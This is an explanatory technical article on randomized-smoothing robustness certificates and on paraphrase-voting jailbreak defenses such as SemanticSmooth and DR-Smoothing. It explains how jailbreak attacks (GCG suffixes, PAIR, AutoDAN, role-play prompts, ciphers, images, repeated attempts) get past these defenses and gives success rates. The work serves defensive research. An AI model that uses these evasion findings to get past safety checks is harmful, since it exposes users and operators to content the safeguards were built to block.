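# Randomized smoothing with paraphrase generators, and what its certificates guarantee

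## How randomized smoothing produces a certificate

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier, a program that assigns a label to an input, provably resistant to small deliberate changes in that input. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. If that label leads by enough, the method can also provide a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the original input within specified limits will change the returned label.

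Computer scientists developed the method for images in 2018 and 2019 and soon adapted it to text. Some recent chatbot defenses keep the sampling and the vote, but have a language model reword the prompt instead of adding noise. Whether the proof still holds after this change depends on which properties of the noise it uses.

### Adversarial inputs and the vote

An adversarial input is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, give the usual formal definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for a model f if x′ lies within a small distance ε of an ordinary input x but f(x′) differs from f(x). In their examples from vision, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds imperceptible noise, and models misread a stop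 sign that has stickers on it, though any driver can still recognize the sign.

Text classifiers have the same weakness. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists sentences that a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels as positive. The label flips to negative when "football" becomes "fo0tba1l", or when "spend two hours" becomes "expend two hours".

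Training a model on adversarial examples tends to make it resist the attacks that produced them, but stronger attacks often still succeed. Because a failed attack never rules out a better one, researchers are interested in proofs of robustness.

The base classifier, f, labels a single input. For a chatbot, f is the model together with a judge that marks each reply as an answer or a refusal. The smoothing distribution, q(·|x), is the distribution of altered copies of an input x. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often to those copies. The vote share, p_A, is the probability that f gives this winning label, A, to a copy drawn from q(·|x). The perturbation set contains the altered inputs that a claimed guarantee covers, such as every image within a certain distance of x or every text that differs from x in at most five words.

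"Certified robustness" normally means a neighborhood guarantee, in which g returns the same label on every member of the perturbation set. Sampling copies of x only gives information about the vote on x, so the theorem has to relate that vote to the votes on x's neighbors.

### The theorem for Gaussian noise

The standard result comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for the same procedure, but with smaller radii. The procedure adds Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each number in the image from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

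Suppose f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and gives no other label with probability above p_B, where p_A is at least p_B. Then g returns A on every input x + δ whose change δ has Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 1.645 for p = 0.95. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.95 for the top class and 0.05 for the runner-up, the radius is 0.82. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

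The radius grows with the winning label's lead and with the amount of noise, but more noise also makes images harder for f to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. Training f on noisy images improves its accuracy under noise, and the theorem still applies because it holds however f was trained. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, fine-tuned a newer vision model on noisy images and reported certifying over 61% accuracy on ImageNet, using the same formula for the radius.

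### Why the theorem holds for any classifier

A few probabilities measured at x can determine the vote at other points x′ where nobody has run the model, because the noise around x overlaps with the noise around x′, and we can calculate the amount of overlap without knowing f.

Picture the noisy copies of x as a cloud centered on x, and the noisy copies of x′ as an identical cloud shifted by δ. At any given point, the formula for the bell curve tells us how much likelier that point is as a copy of x′ than as a copy of x. Now let an adversary design f. The only constraint is that f must give label A to a share p_A of the cloud around x, and the adversary wants label A to win as little as possible of the cloud around x′. The best strategy is to place label A on the points that are common around x and rare around x′, which are those lying furthest back from x′. A result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson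 lemma, confirms that no design does better. The worst classifier therefore splits space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and its vote share for A around x′ is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point. In the example above (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95), a change of length 0.5 leaves label A with at least 0.74 of the vote. At length 0.82 the guaranteed share has fallen to one half and the certificate stops. The actual f is some classifier consistent with the observed votes, so it can do no worse than this one.

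The argument doesn't depend on the internals of f, so the method works on networks far too large to analyze directly. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares at x alone. For any perturbation larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares at x has a different majority at the perturbed point.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, define this kind of certificate in general as the lowest vote at x′ among all classifiers that respond to the noise at x in the same way as the one being certified. They object that real networks need not resemble the worst of these classifiers. They proved that, for noise spread evenly over a ball and certain sharply curved boundaries between labels, the certified vote can be close to 0 when the true vote is close to 1, and that the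 gap widens with the number of dimensions. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, nearly half of the correctly classified images showed signs of an understated certificate. An understated certificate is still valid, but the possibility of understatement means that a missing certificate is no evidence that an attack exists.

The argument needs four ingredients:

1. A known noise distribution, so that the probability of each altered copy is a matter of calculation.
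2. A stated perturbation set, such as all images within distance R.
3. A computable overlap between the noise around x and the noise around every x′ in that set.
4. A confidence level for the sampling.

The certificate has a confidence level because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. One estimates it from random copies of the input and uses a lower bound that is wrong with some small probability α. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and set α to 0.001, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius within which g was not robust.

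### Masking words

Gaussian noise can be added to an image's pixel values but not to words, so smoothing for text can use random masking instead. Random masking replaces most of the words with a blank symbol and keeps a few chosen at random. The classifier f then labels the masked text.

Levine and Feizi first published the theorem behind this method, for pixels, in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they kept 45 pixels per copy and certified more than half of the test images against any change to 8 pixels. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to text and called it RanMASK.

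The proof is shorter than the Gaussian one. Take a text x of h words, of which each copy shows k, and let x′ differ from x in d words, in the same positions. Draw one random choice of visible positions and apply it to both texts. If all d changed words are hidden, the two masked copies are identical, so f must give them the same label. Votes can differ only when at least one changed word is visible, and that happens with probability

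Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k)/C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. In the worst case the attacker wins every one of those copies. The vote share for A at x′ is therefore at least p_A − Δ, and if this exceeds one half, g still returns A.

Zeng and colleagues explain their method with the slightly different intuition that a masked copy will rarely show all of the altered words at once, and that a few of them are seldom enough to fool the classifier. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to models that rank documents, starts from the same idea. This intuition may well explain how masking performs against actual attacks, but the certificate does not depend on it, because the proof treats every copy that shows even one altered word as misclassified.

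### A 20-word text

Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy shows 2 of them, and the vote share is 0.95. There are C(20, 2) = 190 possible copies. If an attacker changes five words, C(15, 2) = 105 copies hide all five changed words and the other 85 show at least one. The table gives these counts for one to six changed words.

| Changed words (d) | Copies showing a changed word, of 190 | Δ | Lowest possible vote share at x′ |
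|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 37 | 0.195 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 54 | 0.284 | 0.666 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.368 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 85 | 0.447 | 0.503 |
| 6 | 99 | 0.521 | 0.429 |

The certificate covers five changed words but not six. A share of at least 0.95 means at least 181 of the 190 votes. Changing five words can remove up to 85 of them, which would leave 96, only one more than half. With 180 votes, the worst case would be a tie. Changing six words could reduce even a unanimous vote from 190 to 91, less than half, so no lead is large enough.

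A text this short has only 190 copies, so one could label them all and compute p_A exactly. For a 231-word film review with 23 words visible, the number of copies has more than thirty digits, so p_A can only be estimated by sampling.

The condition in the RanMASK article is slightly easier to satisfy than the one used here. Zeng and colleagues require p_A − βΔ > 0.5, where β is the probability that f gives label A to a masked copy of x in which at least one of the words under attack is visible. Including β is valid because the attacker can only take away votes that A already had. But β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues averaged it over randomly chosen sets of words, found the average very close to p_A, and used p_A instead. For the 20-word text, the left side is then 0.525 at five changed words and 0.455 at six, so the answer is five under either condition.

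The two conditions do not always agree. Suppose label A has 175 votes of 190, a share of 0.921. With p_A standing in for β, the lowest share after five changes is calculated as 0.509, and the text passes. But suppose the 15 copies that voted against A all hide the five words that the attacker chooses. Then all 85 copies showing any of those words voted for A, so the true β is 1. The attacker can in principle flip all 85, leaving A with 90 votes, too few to win. The substitution fails because p_A reflects an average over random words, while the attacker can pick words for which β is higher. Setting β to 1 restores Levine and Feizi's bound, which holds for any choice of words and here certifies four changes.

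The approximation may inflate RanMASK's headline figure. On AGNEWS, a collection of short news items, Zeng and colleagues masked 90% of the words and reported that more than half of the texts were safe against any change to five words, at an accuracy of 91.1%. These texts average about 38 words, which leaves four visible. At that length, a proof for five words requires a vote share above 0.946 with β at 1, but only above 0.902 with the approximation, so some of the texts counted may have a proof for fewer than five words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on the same dataset in *CERT-ED* and got a median of two words at 93.9% accuracy. The two experiments also differ in other settings, so the gap does not measure the effect of the approximation.

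A task tolerates more masking when the evidence for a label is spread over many words, as with the topic of a news item. The sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective. On SST2, a set of review sentences, Zeng and colleagues could certify predictions against changes to at most two words. With 90% of the words masked, their SST2 classifier was right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing between two labels.

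A certificate specifies the kinds of change it covers as well as the limit of five. Masking certificates cover replacements of any kind (synonyms, misspellings, nonsense) as long as every other word stays in its place. Zeng and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage over earlier methods, which had to assume that the defender knew the attacker's list of synonyms. But Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions.

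Their method deletes words at random, whereas RanMASK masks them, and its guarantee covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. If each word has a 90% chance of deletion and the winning label has 0.95 of the vote against 0.05, their formula also gives a guarantee for up to five edits. The new perturbation set required a new noise distribution and a new calculation of the overlap. *CluCERT* (2025) comes closer to rewording. It masks some words and replaces them with similar ones, so the altered copies read like ordinary text. The overlap then depends on how the replacement words are chosen, so it can no longer be calculated just by counting masked positions.

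### A stable vote and a correct vote

The theorems so far show when the vote stays the same, but not whether the label is right. If f mislabels x in 95% of its masked copies, the 20-word certificate still holds, and it guarantees that the label stays wrong when an attacker changes five words.

Researchers measure correctness by testing on inputs whose true labels they already know. The certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues counts an image only if g labels it correctly and the certificate reaches the stated radius. On ImageNet, this was 49% at radius 0.5, compared with a plain accuracy of 67%, so 18 of every 100 images were labeled correctly but had no certificate reaching that radius. The certification procedure in the RanMASK article likewise takes the true label as input and issues no certificate if the vote disagrees with it. A deployed system doesn't have the true label for a new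 input, so it can certify only that its prediction is stable. Its accuracy has to be estimated from past tests on similar inputs.

A certificate can also guarantee that a label stays the same when it should change. Changing five words out of twenty is enough to turn praise into a complaint. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since a few edits change the meaning in some tasks and sentiment can depend on one adjective. In their 2023 article, Zeng and colleagues add the condition that x′ should mean the same as x, and say that people should judge this by hand. The inequality does not need this condition, and Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proved it without one in the preprint of the same title. The guarantee therefore also covers edits that reverse the meaning of a text, for which an unchanged vote is wrong.

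With a chatbot, the two labels are "answer" and "refusal", and the certificate is calculated the same way for both. A harmful prompt can therefore also be certified as "answer". If a 20-word harmful prompt's masked copies get an answer 95% of the time, the certificate guarantees that a majority will still get an answer after any five of the prompt's words are changed.

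## How defenses vote over rewordings of a prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks work only in one exact wording, so one defense that takes little compute is to have a language model paraphrase every incoming prompt and show the chatbot only the paraphrase. Jain and colleagues proposed this in 2023. The outcome depends on one random paraphrase, so a natural extension is to generate several, collect a reply to each, and answer or refuse according to the majority.

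Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) introduced a defense of this kind, SemanticSmooth, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. They present it as randomized smoothing for chatbots, and the procedure follows that of Cohen and colleagues, with rewordings in place of noisy images.

### SemanticSmooth step by step

The defense handles each prompt in five steps:

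1. A language model makes ten altered copies of the prompt.
2. The chatbot replies to each copy separately.
3. A judge marks each reply as an answer or a refusal.
4. The more common mark wins.
5. The user gets one reply, picked at random from those with the winning mark.

The user sees one reply from the majority, such as one of seven refusals out of ten or one of six answers out of ten. An answer chosen this way responds to an altered copy of the user's prompt.

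The defense alters a prompt in seven ways. Three change individual words, by correcting spelling and grammar, putting verbs into the past tense, or replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms. Three rework the whole prompt, by translating it into French, summarizing it or paraphrasing it. The last lays it out as a document with headings such as "task" and "requirement". The chatbot's own model makes these changes, following a written instruction for each. The instruction for paraphrasing is to go sentence by sentence, keep the original intent and leave no sentence out.

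The same instruction can produce different texts because the model picks its words at random. Ji and colleagues limited this randomness by letting the model choose each word only from the most likely options, adding options until their probabilities reached half. Most conceivable rewordings therefore have probability zero, and some copies may be nearly identical, for example when the instruction is to correct spelling and the prompt has no errors.

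The judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI. With ten rewordings, ten replies and ten judgments, the defense makes about thirty model calls for a prompt that would otherwise need one.

Voting makes the chatbot's more common response to a prompt's rewordings even more likely. Suppose the chatbot refuses 70% of the rewordings, and a tie counts as a refusal. A vote over ten independent rewordings then produces a refusal about 95% of the time. But if the chatbot refuses only 30% of the rewordings, the vote produces a refusal about 15% of the time, half as often as a single rewording would. Voting therefore weakens the defense against attacks that still work under most rewordings.

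Ji and colleagues support SemanticSmooth only with experiments and give no theorem or certificate in the main text or the appendices. They don't define a perturbation set or calculate how much the rewordings of one prompt overlap with those of another.

### Choosing a rewording for each prompt

The seven alterations suit different prompts. Spelling correction disrupts an attack made of random-looking characters but leaves a fluent one intact. Summarizing may remove the fictional story around a harmful request, but it may also remove details an ordinary user needs.

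SemanticSmooth therefore has a version with a policy network, a small model that reads the prompt and gives each alteration a probability. Each copy then gets an alteration drawn with those probabilities. In the notation for smoothing distributions, the probability of a reworded text y is

q(y|x) = Σ π(T|x) · q_T(y|x),

where the sum runs over the seven alterations T, π(T|x) is the probability that the policy gives to T, and q_T(y|x) is the probability that T turns x into y. An attacker who edits x can affect both factors. The edit may lead the model to write different paraphrases, and it may lead the policy to choose spelling correction where it would have chosen a summary.

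The policy was trained on 50 prompts from each of two attacks, GCG and PAIR, and on 50 ordinary instructions. Training rewarded refusals and penalized answers on attack prompts, and rewarded correct answers on ordinary ones. The reward depended on one altered copy at a time, so training took less compute than it would have with the full vote.

After training, the policy mostly chose summaries and the document layout for attack prompts, but spelling correction and tense changes for ordinary ones. It had in effect learned to tell jailbreaks from normal requests, which may account for much of its advantage. This also gives attackers a reason to make jailbreaks look ordinary.

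### Attack success in the original experiments

Ji and colleagues tested the defense on 50 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection. The chatbots were Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5-turbo. All three date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

GCG uses an automated search to find a nonsensical string and appends it to the request. PAIR has a second language model write readable jailbreaks and revise them after each failure. AutoDAN refines hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. In a transferred attack, the attacker prepares the prompt against the undefended chatbot and then tries it on the defended one. An adaptive attack runs against the defended system from the start.

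The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna in percent, followed by two scores on harmless tasks. InstructionFollow measures how often the reply meets checkable requirements, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 rates the reply above an older model's.

| Defense on Vicuna | GCG, transferred | PAIR, transferred | AutoDAN, transferred | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instruction-Follow | AlpacaEval |
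|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 90 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20 | 36 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 29.8 | 72.2 |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 66 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| Vote over summaries | 4 | 28 | 28 | 38 | 46 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| Vote over a random mix of alterations | 8 | 44 | 44 | 58 | 68 | 30.7 | 68.2 |
| Vote with the learned policy | 2 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

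Voting over paraphrases worked well against transferred GCG attacks, but about half of the AutoDAN attacks still succeeded. It was much less effective against adaptive attacks, lowering PAIR's success rate from 76% to 64%, a difference of six requests out of 50. The learned policy was clearly better, though adaptive PAIR and AutoDAN still succeeded 34% and 42% of the time.

The vote itself seems to have added little, since one paraphrase without a vote did about as well against PAIR and AutoDAN as a vote over ten. The single paraphrase let through slightly fewer attacks in three of the four columns and slightly more in the other (adaptive PAIR), and no difference is larger than three requests out of 50. The comparison isn't clean, because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the single paraphrases and Vicuna wrote the ones for the vote. Still, these results are what one would expect if voting helps with some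 prompts and hurts with others. Summaries made a much bigger difference than voting, probably because they discard more of the attacker's text.

The learned policy also made adaptive attacks on the other two chatbots less successful, but did not eliminate them. PAIR's success rate fell from 52% to 20% on GPT-3.5-turbo and from 16% to 2% on Llama-2. AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 36% to 18%.

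The drop in performance on harmless tasks varied a good deal by model. With the learned policy, Vicuna and GPT-3.5-turbo lost between two and three points on each benchmark, while Llama-2 fell from 44.7% to 31.1% on InstructionFollow and from 90.4% to 81.9% on AlpacaEval. Ji and colleagues describe performance on harmless inputs as often comparable to that of undefended models, which is a fair description of Vicuna and GPT-3.5-turbo but not of Llama-2.

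A rewording can spoil a harmless request by keeping its general meaning but losing a requirement that depends on exact words. In one of their examples, a user asks for a poem that ends with the exact phrase "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" The synonym step rewrites the quoted phrase too, so the chatbot ends its poem with the wrong line.

### What survives a paraphrase

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish to people, but a paraphraser often turns them into readable instructions. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 successful GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. In 83 of them, the suffix had become an instruction, most often about the format of the output or the use of programming code. In the other 17, the suffix had disappeared.

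These instructions also matched what the chatbot had done with the original gibberish. Ji and colleagues showed people a reply to a GCG prompt, together with two paraphrased prompts, and asked which one had led to the reply. The two prompts made the same harmful request but came from different suffixes. People chose correctly 74% of the time.

So paraphrasing does not reliably remove what an attacker adds, and often restates it in plain language. Most GCG attacks still fail after paraphrasing, perhaps because the chatbot then recognizes the harmful request more easily. But the rewordings depend on the attacker's text, which matters for any proof. The masking certificate relies on counting the copies that hide every changed word. Paraphrasing has no comparable count, because the paraphraser reads the whole prompt, including the suffix, before it writes anything.

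A paraphrase can also lose text that the classifier needs. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports tests of single-paraphrase preprocessing on language models used as text classifiers. With GPT-4o, paraphrasing countered 22% of one kind of attack and 40% of another on a text-message spam filter, but only 2% and 4% on a hate speech detector. The paper's explanation is that the paraphraser, itself trained to avoid hateful language, toned down the hateful messages, which made the detector even less likely to flag them.

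### Random edits before the rewording

DR-Smoothing, introduced by Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, randomly edits each copy of the prompt before rewording it. The edits insert, swap or overwrite characters, or insert, delete or replace words. A language model then rewrites each edited copy into ordinary text, using the same seven alterations as SemanticSmooth. The chatbot replies to the rewritten copies, and the defense accepts the prompt only if a judge marks more than half of the replies as answers, so a tie means refusal.

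The edits are meant to break up the attack, and the rewriting is meant to give the chatbot readable text again. SmoothLLM, an earlier defense that also has a conditional certificate, makes only character edits and sends the damaged text straight to the chatbot. The guarantee in the DR-Smoothing article's title concerns how often the vote refuses a given prompt, once the refusal rate for single copies is high enough.

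If the vote rejects a prompt, DR-Smoothing returns one of the refusals, as SemanticSmooth does. If the vote accepts it, DR-Smoothing sends the original prompt to the chatbot and returns the new reply. Lin and colleagues write this as a reply to G, their symbol for the question without the attacker's additions. A deployed defense receives only the full prompt and cannot separate the question from those additions, so it would have to answer the prompt as it arrived.

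This avoids the problem with the poem, since the chatbot receives the user's exact words. But the vote covers only the decision to answer, and the judge never checks the reply that reaches the user. Suppose the edits and rewriting distort a jailbreak so much that eight of its ten copies ask for something harmless. The chatbot answers those eight, the prompt passes the vote, and DR-Smoothing then gives the chatbot the original jailbreak. SemanticSmooth would have returned one of the harmless answers.

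DR-Smoothing did somewhat better than SemanticSmooth in the experiments. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, against both defenses with a learned policy. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Chatbot | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, Semantic-Smooth | PAIR, DR-Smoothing | AutoDAN-Turbo, no defense | AutoDAN-Turbo, Semantic-Smooth | AutoDAN-Turbo, DR-Smoothing | Adaptive PAIR, Semantic-Smooth | Adaptive PAIR, DR-Smoothing |
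|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98 | 22 | 20 | 80 | 44 | 38 | 28 | 22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 4 | 2 | 31 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 14 | 10 | 60 | 46 | 38 | 16 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56 | 24 | 12 | 64 | 38 | 31 | 22 | 16 |

Some of the differences are tiny, though Lin and colleagues call the improvement significant. Every PAIR rate is an even percentage, as it would be with 50 test requests. If there were 50, the difference between 20% and 22% on Vicuna is one request. The stronger evidence is that DR-Smoothing has the lower rate in all twelve comparisons.

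DR-Smoothing also did better than SemanticSmooth on harmless instructions. Vicuna met the requirements 36.7% of the time with DR-Smoothing and 35.4% with SemanticSmooth, compared with 38.1% without a defense. Erase-and-Check, a defense that deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, let through fewer adaptive PAIR attacks than DR-Smoothing on three of the four chatbots (12% against 22% on Vicuna) and tied with it at 2% on Llama-2, but it cut Vicuna's score on harmless instructions to 19.3%.

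To show that two stages are better than one, Lin and colleagues removed the rewriting and kept the random edits. GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5 then rose from 1.0% to 10.3%. Their comparison didn't include rewriting without edits, but SemanticSmooth is close to that, and GCG succeeded against it 2.4% of the time. Most of the protection against GCG therefore seems to come from the rewriting, with a small gain from the edits.

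The kind of edit also matters. With ten copies and 10% of the text disrupted, character edits cut GCG's success rate from 95% to between 3% and 10%, but PAIR still succeeded at least 72% of the time. Word edits worked less well against GCG, which succeeded 17% to 26% of the time, but better against PAIR, which succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. A readable jailbreak can survive many typing errors because they leave its meaning intact. The defense picks between the two kinds of edit at random because the type of attack isn't known in advance.

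Ten copies took 7.7 seconds and one took 0.7. Lin and colleagues suggest using two copies when speed matters. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and kept GCG's success rate at or below 1%, in a test where it was 49.4% without a defense. When ties count as refusals, one refusal from two copies blocks a prompt. This helps stop attacks, but one mistaken refusal also blocks a harmless prompt.

### Independent tests on newer models

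A defense's designers usually choose the attacks for its first tests. In 2026, other researchers tested SemanticSmooth on newer models with other attacks, and it did much worse.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SemanticSmooth on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreaks from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and academic datasets. The prompts were fluent, relied on role-play or invented scenarios, and had no strange suffix for a rewording to disrupt. Nobody had adapted them to the defense. Before seeing the results, Pratap and colleagues predicted that SemanticSmooth would fail, because a rewording that keeps the meaning of such a prompt also keeps the attack.

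The average attack success rate rose from 13.3% without a defense to 16.0% with voting over seven reworded copies of each prompt. Four of the six models already refused all 100 jailbreaks without the defense, so they had no room to improve. The rate rose on the other two, from 24% to 32% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% for IBM's Granite 4.1.

Pratap and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase sometimes puts a request in a form that the model hasn't learned to refuse. The vote could also contribute, since it makes an answer more likely whenever most rewordings get one. But the increases may be due to chance, as neither Phi-4's (p about 0.15) nor Granite's (p about 0.28) is statistically significant on a standard two-proportion test that treats the conversations as independent. The data show no sign that SemanticSmooth helped, but they don't establish that it did harm.

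Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, used a stricter measure. They ran eleven attacks for each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded, because a real attacker can try them all. The attacks included disguising the request as mathematics, code or a cipher, and placing it inside an image. On two models that accept both text and images, SemanticSmooth lowered the share of broken requests from 89% to 81% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and from 94% to 83% (InternVL3-8B). The paper reports an uncertainty of eight to ten points for each rate, so the reductions, especially the first, could be small or absent. Six of the attacks used images, which made the test hard for a defense designed for text.

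Using more rewordings didn't help against an attacker who can choose among attacks. When Zhang and colleagues went from five reworded copies to ten, eight of the eleven attacks became less successful and their average success rate across all eleven fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of requests that at least one attack could break rose from 81% to 83%.

SemanticSmooth was more useful when combined with a defense by Zhang and colleagues that decodes disguised requests before a safety filter checks them. The two defenses failed on mostly different requests, and together they reduced the share of requests on which attacks succeeded to 30% in a test with one model and one filter. They also refused 84% of harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, which is far too many for ordinary use.

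*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a similar weakness when an attacker submits many variants of the same request. On Llama and Qwen models, SemanticSmooth greatly reduced the success rate of a single attempt but barely changed the success rate over 100 attempts. In one test with the defense in place, an attempt succeeded 3.7% of the time on average, but the attacker obtained answers to 23.6% of the harmful requests within ten attempts and 67% within 100.

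## What a sample of rewordings proves about one input

The attack success rates reported so far are averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, sampling can also prove that at least a certain share of its rewordings get the same label. This is the single-input guarantee. The proof doesn't depend on how the generator picks its words, so it works for a paraphrase generator as well as for Gaussian noise.

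### From a count of votes to a bound

For a text x, we draw n rewordings independently from q(·|x). The base classifier f labels each one, and k of them get a given label A. Each draw has the same probability p_A of getting label A, so k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

Nobody knows p_A, but a low p_A makes a high count unlikely. The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, turns this into a number. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives a definition that amounts to solving

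P(Bin(n, p_L) ≥ k) = α

for p_L, where Bin(n, p) is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At any share below p_L, a count of k or more would have a probability below α.

The calculated p_L can be higher than the true p_A only if the sample produced a count so high that, at the true p_A, counts at least that high have a probability of at most α. This happens in at most a fraction α of samples, so p_A is at least p_L with confidence 1 − α. If p_L is above one half, the smoothed classifier g returns A on x with the same confidence.

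| Votes for A | Lower bound on p_A at 95% confidence | Lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.493 | 0.282 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.606 | 0.376 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.741 | 0.501 |
| 94 of 100 | 0.885 | 0.830 |
| 940 of 1,000 | 0.926 | 0.913 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

If 940 of 1,000 rewordings agree, the vote share is at least about 0.91 at 99.9% confidence. SemanticSmooth uses only ten rewordings, and eight votes out of ten don't establish a majority at 95% confidence, because a fair coin gives eight or more heads 5.5% of the time.

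When all n votes agree, the equation reduces to p_L = α^(1/n). Voráček points out that this is the highest share the equation can certify from n votes, however robust the input is. He also gives a randomized version of the bound that is never lower and usually higher. For ten unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence, the median of this randomized bound is still only 0.54.

The bound applies to the vote over all the generator's rewordings, weighted by their probabilities. A deployed defense votes over a few fresh rewordings, so its result can differ from g's. Ten fresh rewordings give A a majority more than 99.9% of the time if A's vote share is 0.913, but only 38% of the time if it is 0.501.

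Certifying one prompt takes a lot of computation. Each copy takes about three model calls, so 1,000 copies take about 3,000. The 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used per image would take about 300,000.

The confidence level describes the procedure over many uses. If a company certifies 10,000 prompts at 99.9%, it should expect up to ten of the bounds to be too high, and it can't tell which ones.

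### What can go wrong with the sample

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. Asking a model to list ten paraphrases in one reply breaks this assumption, because the model conditions each paraphrase on the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 rewordings come from 100 such replies. In the worst case, all ten rewordings in each reply get the same label, so the 940 votes amount to only 94 independent votes out of 100, and the lower bound at 99.9% confidence falls from 0.913 to 0.830. Ji and colleagues suggest getting the copies by asking the model for multiple answers, which keeps the draws independent if the model generates each answer separately.

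*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a test of how language models choose which of two things to protect, such as a dog or a watercolor left out in the rain. The test's 285 questions belong to 34 families of related scenarios. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families, so that related questions did not count as independent evidence.

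Identical rewordings in the sample are harmless, because independent draws sometimes coincide and a common rewording should appear more often than a rare one. Deleting the repeats would bias the count toward rare rewordings.

The draws must also come from the same generator. Many generators run on a company's servers, and the company can replace the model at any time. Ji and colleagues used dated versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, which at least identifies the model. A bound calculated with one version holds only for that version, with the same instruction and sampling settings. After an update, the bound still holds for the old generator, which the defense no longer uses.

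The base classifier f includes the judge, so the bound applies to replies that the judge marks as refusals, and it stays valid for those even when the judge is wrong. The bound for actual refusals can be lower. If the judge wrongly marks answers as refusals in 5% of all copies, a bound of 0.913 on marked refusals gives only 0.863 for actual ones. An automatic judge can be much less reliable than that. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a program that detects biased replies agreed with people in 76% of cases. If a refusal judge disagreed with people in the other 24%, always by marking answers as refusals, the bound would fall to 0.673.

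A subtler mistake is to keep sampling until the 95% bound exceeds one half. Suppose the true vote is evenly split and someone recalculates the bound after every vote. It will exceed one half within 13 votes 7.9% of the time, although the stated error is 5%. With no limit on the number of votes, the bound is certain to exceed one half eventually.

Voráček considers what to do when even 100,000 samples are inconclusive. Drawing more samples and testing again is not allowed, because the first test has already used up the permitted error α. His remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold together with probability 1 − α, so sampling can stop at any point. One version recalculates the bound only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and allows an error of α/(k(k+1)) at size 2^k, so that the errors add up to α over an unlimited number of tests. At α = 0.001, a test at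 1,024 samples is allowed an error of about 0.000009, so the bound is somewhat lower than it would be for a sample size fixed in advance. *CITE* (2026) develops bounds of this kind for majority votes over a language model's answers.

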